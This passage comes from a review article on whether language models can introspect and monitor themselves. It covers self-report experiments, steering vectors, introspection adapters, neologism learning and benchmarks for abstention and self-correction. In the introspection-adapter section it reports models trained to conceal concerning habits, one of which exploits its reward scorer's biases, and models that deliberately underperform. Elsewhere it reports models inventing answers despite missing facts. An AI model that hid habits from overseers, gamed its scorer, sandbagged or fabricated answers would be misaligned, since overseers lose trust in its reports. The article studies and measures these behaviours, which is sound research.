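| Preferences it already had, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

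The first row is a control for common sense. The researchers asked the original models the same questions about how they weighted each attribute, then compared their answers with the weights the trained models used. If the two had matched, the trained models might only have been reporting what most buyers want. For the third row, the researchers trained each model on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested it on the other half. The highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80.

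The last two rows concern new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, whose preferences the models had to imagine. The improvement suggests that the models learned more than a list of answers from the training. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because general knowledge about cereal buyers could guide both the choice and the report, and the control in the first row doesn't cover this case.

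Nobody wrote down "a taste for small flats with high ceilings" for the model, although every term in it is familiar. Theory relativity, the principle that a machine can reflect only in the terms of some theory, allows for such new combinations, since even the warehouse planner could combine its designers' terms in ways they hadn't listed.

### When training installs the description too

In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett raise the worry that whatever gives a model a trait could also cause the model to report that trait, without the report depending on the trait itself. Similarly, a course might make a shy man bolder and also get him into the habit of calling himself bold. His description would be true, but he would go on giving it if the boldness wore off, because he never checks.

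The objection applies to Betley's, Plunkett's and Vaugrante's studies. Betley and colleagues had acknowledged that the behaviour and the report might be "two different effects of the same training data". The distinction matters in practice because a model that has only stored the sentence "I am risk-seeking" may repeat it in an unfamiliar situation where it acts cautiously.

A model can appear to describe its own behavior when it is only repeating what it was trained to do. In an experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to produce randomly chosen words as the first or second word of its replies, then asked it questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" The model tended to give the trained word, although it had never seen such a question. But a model that has learned to begin its replies with a certain word may begin this one with it too.

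Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a mechanism that could explain Betley's main result. They trained Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices through a small add-on to a single layer. The add-on contributed almost the same vector to the activations whatever the text, even for a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the safety-trained model, the words closest to this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". When they left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a fixed vector to add to its activations, they got both the choices and the matching self-description. Bozoukov and colleagues found the same for insecure code and the word game. Their vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, which counts against a general faculty of self-description.

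Whether this is bypassing depends on what we take the state to be. If the state is the vector, the report does depend on it. If the state is the tendency to choose risky options, the vector causes both the tendency and the report, and the report need not depend on the tendency. Lindsey takes something like the first view and concludes that the self-descriptions come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. The second view seems safer, because a vector that pushes a model towards everything to do with risk might also make "risky" a likely answer to questions about other people, which researchers could test by asking the model such questions.

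Morris and Plunkett at first exempted only Lindsey's question about whether the model detects an injected thought. Naming the thought isn't exempt, because the vector itself makes the model more likely to say the name. They qualified the exemption after a commenter suggested that a model inclined to talk about the ocean might say "yes" so that it could then do so. Lindsey then reworded the prompt so that a model could also talk about a concept of its choice after answering "no", and got similar results.

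### Training a model to explain its own computations

Another approach is to train models on questions about themselves that researchers can answer by experimenting on the network. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used three kinds of question. For the first, they inserted a vector from inside the network into the prompt as if it were a word, and asked what sort of text activates it, with answers such as "city names". The second asked what would happen to the model's output if some of its activations were replaced with those from another sentence. The third asked how the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed.

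The researchers also trained other models to answer the same questions about the same target model, to test whether a model explains itself better than other models explain it. The table shows the share of explanations of Qwen3-8B that were completely right.

| Question | Qwen, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing activations | 64% | 54% | 5% |
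| Effect of removing a hint | 83% | 58% | 9% |

So Qwen did explain itself better, but only after training. The vector descriptions, for which the target was Llama 3.1 8B, suggest a reason for this advantage. The researchers measured how well each description predicted when a vector would be active. On ordinary activations, a kind of vector not used in training, Llama's descriptions of itself scored 50 out of 100, while Qwen scored 21 and a Llama model almost nine times larger scored 34. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the target, scored 49, so a close relative had nearly the same advantage as the model itself. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the similarity between the describing model's activations and the target's.

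The models in this experiment learned from English labels for the vectors, so their vocabulary was human. Llama's descriptions still predicted activity slightly better than the labels did (45 against 43), because some of the labels were poor. A model can evidently improve on a particular description it was taught while using the same vocabulary.

Li's trained model also describes the network as it was before the training, and the training may have changed the network. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used this kind of change to test for causal bypassing. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change without a hint, using correct explanations of its original behaviour. The training changed some of its answers, so the explanations for those cases became out of date. If the model had only learned to reproduce the explanations it was trained on, it should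 have kept giving the old ones. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, it favoured the new one 79% of the time. The corresponding figures were 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals.

The effect appeared only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. In a model trained this way, swapping activations at different points in the network changed the answer and the explanation together, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without this constraint. This is the best reply so far to the bypassing objection, and it fits Atkinson and colleagues' finding that models with accurate self-reports tend to use the same parts of the network for choosing and reporting. The model might still be simulating its answer to the altered question, and Guo and colleagues do not claim that it has metacognitive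 awareness.

Blandfort and Pawar had less success with broader tendencies. After they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models partly described what they had been like before the training. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a report can draw on a single answer because the network computes it in one pass, but the network never computes how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations.

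In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got models to report many general behaviours. They gave hundreds of copies of a model different habits, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context, and trained one small add-on that made each copy describe its own habit. They then attached the add-on to 56 models from another project that had concerning habits and had been trained not to confess them. Of these, 50 described their habit correctly at least once. In a separate test, Qwen models without an add-on described their habits less than 10% of the time.

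One model in the study had learned dozens of habits that served a single hidden aim, to exploit the biases of the system that scored its replies. With the add-on, it reported 16 of 52 habits, up from 2, but it never mentioned the aim. The researchers had trained the add-on to describe one behaviour at a time, so the model may have lacked practice in looking for what several behaviours have in common. The add-on also made mistakes. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of replies from two models that did underperform, and in 16% of replies from models with other faults.

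### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new, meaningless token to Gemma 3 4B. They froze the model's existing weights and trained only the list of numbers that represents the token. Each training prompt ended by asking for a "[new token] answer", and the example replies all shared a behaviour, such as being one sentence long or being wrong. Across seven such behaviours, using the new token closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal replies and the training examples.

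The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant, which no training example had explained. For the word that produced wrong answers, Gemma's explanation was that such responses showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The researchers tested each explanation by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the same behaviour followed. Longer explanations closed 83% of the gap on average, and the best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

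The first figure somewhat overstates how well Gemma described itself. A stronger model, Gemini, wrote the longer explanations by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions, and those answers sometimes displayed the behaviour instead of describing it. For a word that made replies overuse "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based its explanation on the repeated "likes" in the answers.

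Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new token that meant a one-sentence answer. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 43 sentences to 16. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new token, also gave much shorter replies. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Gemma used an English word in a sense that English speakers don't give it, and another model responded to that sense.

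All but one of the behaviours were easy to describe in English. The exception came from a further experiment, in which the researchers taught Gemma a word for replies to which Gemini would assign a higher probability. People have no everyday concept of that. Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time when asked with the new word, and 28% when the researchers gave it five examples instead. This shows that Gemma could use the word, but doesn't show whether it could explain what the word meant.

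The rest of the network stayed frozen, so training can't have installed a separate description elsewhere in the weights. But the same new token produced both the behaviour and the explanation, so this case resembles Wang's single vector. The model also explains how it responds to a word, which is only a small part of how it works.

Later studies have mostly put new words to practical use. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) asks its models similar questions about what their new words mean. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) teaches a model a word for an unwanted trait by training it to answer questions about the trait. It then uses the word as the entire system prompt during further training and removes it before release. Training on those questions probably gives the word a richer meaning, but it also makes the word unsuitable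 for testing self-description, since the model has practised answering questions about the trait.

### What Jones taught his neighbours

All of this self-description relies on borrowed concepts. In 1956, Wilfrid Sellars used a story to explore whether such concepts can give people real knowledge of their own minds. In *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, Garfield (1989) considered it the period's most important work of philosophical science fiction for the philosophy of mind.

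In the myth of Jones, which Tripodi restates as an argument in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, our ancestors can talk and discuss what their words mean, but have no concept of an inner thought. One of them, Jones, wonders why people act intelligently even when they say nothing. He proposes that they have inner episodes something like silent speech, which he calls thoughts. His neighbours learn to use the theory to explain one another, and then themselves, from what they do. Jones then trains them by approving when someone says "I'm thinking about dinner" and their behaviour bears it out. In time they can say such things correctly without observing their own behaviour.

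If Sellars is right, a concept can begin as a theory about other people and still give its user direct knowledge of themselves. So borrowing a concept does not in itself prevent self-knowledge. But the neighbours in his story finally needed someone with independent evidence to correct their reports until their words matched their states.

Language models get the theory from pretraining but usually miss Jones's final lesson. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, and note that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. Plunkett, Li and Shenoy each supplied something like that lesson, and self-reports improved greatly in all three cases. The parallel works better for thoughts than for feelings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, Sellars explained thoughts roughly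 by the role they play but stressed the intrinsic character of sensations. Correcting a model's reports wouldn't show that it has sensations.

Unlike his neighbours, Jones made the concept of a thought himself, by modelling it on speech. To go beyond its inherited concepts, a model would have to do the same for some state of its own that human psychology has no term for. Theory relativity doesn't rule this out, because the theory need not come from a designer.

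### What a decisive test would need

The test would have to start with an internal state that has no human name. Researchers could choose a direction in a model's activations that people can't describe and that a separate program can't predict from the text. A different team, Li and colleagues, used nameless directions in their neurofeedback experiments, but a classifier could predict the labels from the words as well as the models did, so those directions don't meet the second condition. *In-Context Neurofeedback* also concludes that earlier successes at controlling activations could have a superficial cause.

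The model would also need a word for the state it is in. Researchers could teach it one from examples alone, as Hewitt did for a style of reply. They would measure the state from the model's activations so that they didn't have to rely on its self-reports.

Next, researchers would change the model's internal state while keeping the text the same, as Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues did, and check whether the model's report changed with it. But the state in that study was easy to describe in English. The new test should also include equally large changes in other directions, because a model that only detects that something is odd would use its new word for those too. If a closely related model given the same examples did at least as well, the report would not show that the first model had private access to its own state.

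A model could pass all these tests with a simple link from the state to the word, like a warning light. To show that it has a concept of the state, it would have to use the word in ways it had not practised, such as predicting which of its answers will be wrong when it is in the state, or saying how the state differs from uncertainty.

Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have no access to the state, or it might have access but be unable to learn a word for it from examples. Researchers should therefore run the same procedure on a state that has a familiar name and shows up equally strongly in the activations. If the model learned a new word for the familiar state but not for the unnamed one, that would be good evidence that the concepts it was given limit what it can report about itself.

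## Do models act on what they know about themselves?

Self-knowledge is of little use to a system that doesn't act on it. The student in Nelson and Narens's example judges how well they know a word to decide whether to keep studying it. People also use such judgements to decide when to withhold an answer. In a 1996 experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith had people answer questions and then choose which answers to submit, and measured how well those choices tracked accuracy. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* adapts this experiment for language models.

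A model's choices are also more trustworthy evidence of self-knowledge than its statements. Psychologists can't ask an animal how sure it is, so they let it skip trials and check whether it skips the ones it would have got wrong. The same design suits language models. A model could learn to express doubt by imitating the people in its training text, but that text doesn't show which of 500 obscure questions that particular model should skip.

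### Answering a question or handing it over

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, turned the animal experiments into two games for 17 models. In the Delegate Game, the model first sees how often a fictional teammate was right on 50 questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. Ackerman had already recorded which questions each model could answer alone, and so could check whether it passed the ones it couldn't answer to the teammate.

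A model might do this just by recognising questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for the question's subject, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Where a model's output probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

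Many models still passed more often on questions they would have missed than on those they would have answered correctly, and newer models generally did better. But the effect was small. The correlation between a model's decisions and its earlier accuracy never exceeded 0.3. The correlation with its earlier uncertainty, measured by how widely it had spread its probability over the options, reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better partner would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. Several models passed on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models tended to answer too often, regardless of the teammate's record.

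The controls estimate how hard a question is for people, not for models, and Moran and Whiting found that models largely share a sense of what is hard for models. The Delegate Game shows that models act on something more than a question's surface features. To show that models act on private information, Ackerman would need to find that a model's choices predict its own errors better than another model's choices do.

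The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would have said. Ackerman shows the model a question from the earlier test, tells it that its answer was wrong without revealing the answer, and asks for a different one. In a neutral version, used for comparison, Ackerman tells the model that its answer was lost. The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that Ackerman could not attribute to random choices, implausible choices or added noise. This looks like the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed, but nobody had trained these models to do it.

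*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* asked 20 models to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, withdrawing wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than right ones. Several Gemini models kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek's R1 withdrew over 90% of its answers, although all its answers were right on four of the five tasks.

In another task, a model could answer for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, which *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* treats as monitoring without regulation. That interpretation seems unfair because Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, and a model that is right nine times in ten would usually lower its score by taking a hint for half credit.

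### Whether confidence drives the choice

To find the cause of such choices, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to decline. The less confident GPT-4o had been at first, the more often it declined. Confidence predicted declining about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. They measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o itself answered correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled, which is a tougher control than Ackerman's. But GPT-4o did not choose very well which questions to decline. It declined 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, only slightly better than its 63.7% when it had to answer everything.

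They then changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B directly. Adding a vector for low confidence made it decline 66.5% of questions, and adding the opposite vector made it decline 7.0%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the vector may carry an inclination to decline as well as low confidence, and that inclination would itself make the model decline more. The researchers built the vector by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to declining with cases where it only slightly preferred one, because they wanted the form of confidence that the model uses when it can decline.

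### Declining to answer

Models from 2025 were poor at declining to answer questions, and training them to reason seemed to make them worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its unstated weight. Two reasoning models declined 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy on answerable questions but either didn't help them decline or made them worse at it. Another open model got worse at declining during the stage of post-training that rewards verifiably correct answers.

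The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a 36-minute payphone call whose rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem never states the opening rate. Qwen3-4B tends to notice this, make up a rate and state an exact price. When it explicitly noted a missing fact in its reasoning, it still invented an answer more than 40% of the time.

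Li and Gu trained the model on this one problem for ten steps, guiding it with a copy of itself that was allowed to decline.

| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions it declined | Answerable questions it got right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| With a two-sentence instruction to decline if necessary | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| After training on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% |

Training on a version of the problem with the opening rate restored brought no improvement. Training on the version without it left the internal signal that something was missing about as clear as before, but the model answered despite its own warnings almost ten times less often. So the model could already detect missing information, and training taught it to act on what it detected. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem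 has no solution but fail to say so. However, none of this requires much self-knowledge, since a missing price is a fact about the question that any careful reader could spot.

Declining because one doesn't know the answer is closer to self-monitoring. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them to answer only if confident. The score is

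100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

so a model gains nothing by declining but loses by being wrong. In November 2025 the best score was 4.8, by Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 got more answers right, but it also gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it couldn't get right. By spring 2026 the top score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings was 33, and Artificial Analysis later put GPT-6 Astra at 44. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, and on the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67.

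Most of that rise seems to come from knowing more. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so a score of 67 means it gets about 12% wrong. It therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with about half for Opus 4.1. For two versions of Gemini 4, this rate is much lower, at 4%. But a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate is useful only if the model also answers questions correctly.

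Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) separate caution from discernment more directly in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, then asked the same questions with the right answer replaced by another wrong one. The models could always decline to answer, and a perfect model would decline every time the right answer was missing. When the right answer was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined and ChatGPT Astra declined 63% of the time. Removing it raised the models' rates of declining by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. Software wrote and checked the questions, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

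All eight models were reasoning hard, yet they ranged from never declining to declining most of the time. Reasoning therefore doesn't determine whether a model declines when it should, and it can make declining less likely. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), models received pictures and instructions for a robot, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models declined less often when they reasoned for longer. One suggested explanation is that longer reasoning gives a model more chance to invent a workaround.

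### Correcting one's own mistakes

A model that suspects an error could also try to fix it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. The models struggled to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse.

Reasoning models appeared to change this, because they often re-examine their answers in their written reasoning. For *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point at which a model reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the reasoning passages after a first answer kept the same answer, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This later reasoning made up 17% to 48% of the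 text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure makes the models look worse than they are. On the easier problems, the first answer was usually right, so there was nothing to correct. Kang and colleagues also counted only corrections made after the first full answer, which left out any mistakes a model fixed while working towards it. These limitations do less to explain the result of their training experiment. Models trained on solutions with more second thoughts became about 4 points more accurate, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

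*The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that in models of up to 12 billion weights, most of the effect of self-correction came from changes in the format of the answer. An apparent gain may therefore mean only that the model put an answer it already had into a form the grading program could read.

### Noticing an error or just trying again

Revision also takes extra computation, which improves answers by itself. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it three times. That takes seven calls to the model, so the fair comparison is with seven separate attempts and a vote among their answers. Voting gave better results for models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights.

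Suppose a model faces 100 equally hard problems and has a 60% chance of solving each one on any attempt. Its first attempts give 60 right answers. With seven attempts at each problem, the right answer wins the vote with probability

Σ C(7, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.71, for k from 4 to 7,

even if all the wrong attempts agree with each other. If three rounds of criticism raise the score from 60 to 68, it looks as though the model has learned from its mistakes, but it would have done better by never looking at them.

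To find out whether the model notices errors, researchers could have it flag the answers it doubts and retry only those. Suppose it flags 30 of the 40 wrong answers and 12 of the 60 right ones. It keeps 48 right answers, and its 42 retries produce about 25 more, for a total of 73. If the researchers pick 42 answers at random instead, the retries lose as many right answers as they gain, and the total stays at 60. Both procedures use the same number of retries, so the extra 13 right answers must come from the flags. Flagging also takes fewer calls than voting. Counting one call for each check, the model needs 242 calls to reach 73 right answers, while voting needs 700 to reach 71.

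Real problems vary in difficulty, and the model will tend to flag the hard ones. If retries succeed only 20% of the time on those, the 42 retries give about 8 right answers and the total drops to 56. Retrying lowers the total even though most of the flagged answers were wrong to begin with. The model would have done better to decline the flagged questions, since 48 of its other 58 answers were right. A failure to self-correct is therefore poor evidence that a model can't detect its errors.

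Some evidence points the other way. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding an explicit critique before each revision usually helped, most of all in weaker models. With the critique, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from 55.6% to 58.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems and from 0% to 6.67% on a competition exam, though the second gain is only two problems out of 30.

### Building the ability in or checking from outside

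In their May 2026 position paper, *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi argue that developers should build and test self-monitoring alongside capability, rather than add it as an extra once a model is capable. They want benchmarks that measure both how well a system does a task and how well it manages itself while doing it. By their definition, a confidence score counts as metacognitive only if the system can use it to change what it does, for example by searching for evidence, revising or declining. In stronger cases, the result also changes how the system behaves later.

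Ji and colleagues' main example is software that turns down a loan and advises the applicant on how to qualify. The advice might be correct, since a higher income would reverse the decision, but useless to someone who can't earn more. They think the system should check whether its advice is feasible and well supported before giving it, and qualify or withhold it if not. In response to the objection that this treats machines as people, they define metacognition by its function and make no claim about awareness. They also say metacognition need not be slow, because good regulation includes stopping at the right time.

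The paper reports no experiments, and it concedes that self-correction is fragile and often depends on outside help. An engineer could take that as the best argument for the opposite policy of putting the effort into outside checks. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) summarizes earlier research similarly, noting that some successful methods run the model's code or give it tools, and that self-correction often fails without such feedback. A test runs the program and reports what happened, however sure the model was. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. In Khaitan and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra often mistook a promising reduction for a complete proof. A proof checker would not have made that mistake if the argument had been in a form it could read. Outside checks can also catch cases where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, which were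 the errors that Yax and colleagues' models were worst at detecting.

This argument seems right for code and formal mathematics. It is weaker elsewhere, because no test exists for most medical advice or for a meeting summary, and a test covers only what somebody thought to test. A model also has to use the result. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for using software tools under complicated restrictions, gave models detailed feedback on their errors. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, and OpenAI's o3 only 19%.

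Someone or something must also decide when a check is worth running. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that judges its own knowledge poorly may call tools it doesn't need and ignore the ones it does. Ji and colleagues would count the tools as part of a system's metacognition, which makes their position easier to defend but makes it less clear what they are asking developers to build into the model. Cao and colleagues separate the model's role more clearly. Their model only scores its answers, and a separate program decides whether to retry. This design uses whatever the model can detect about itself without relying on the model to act on it.
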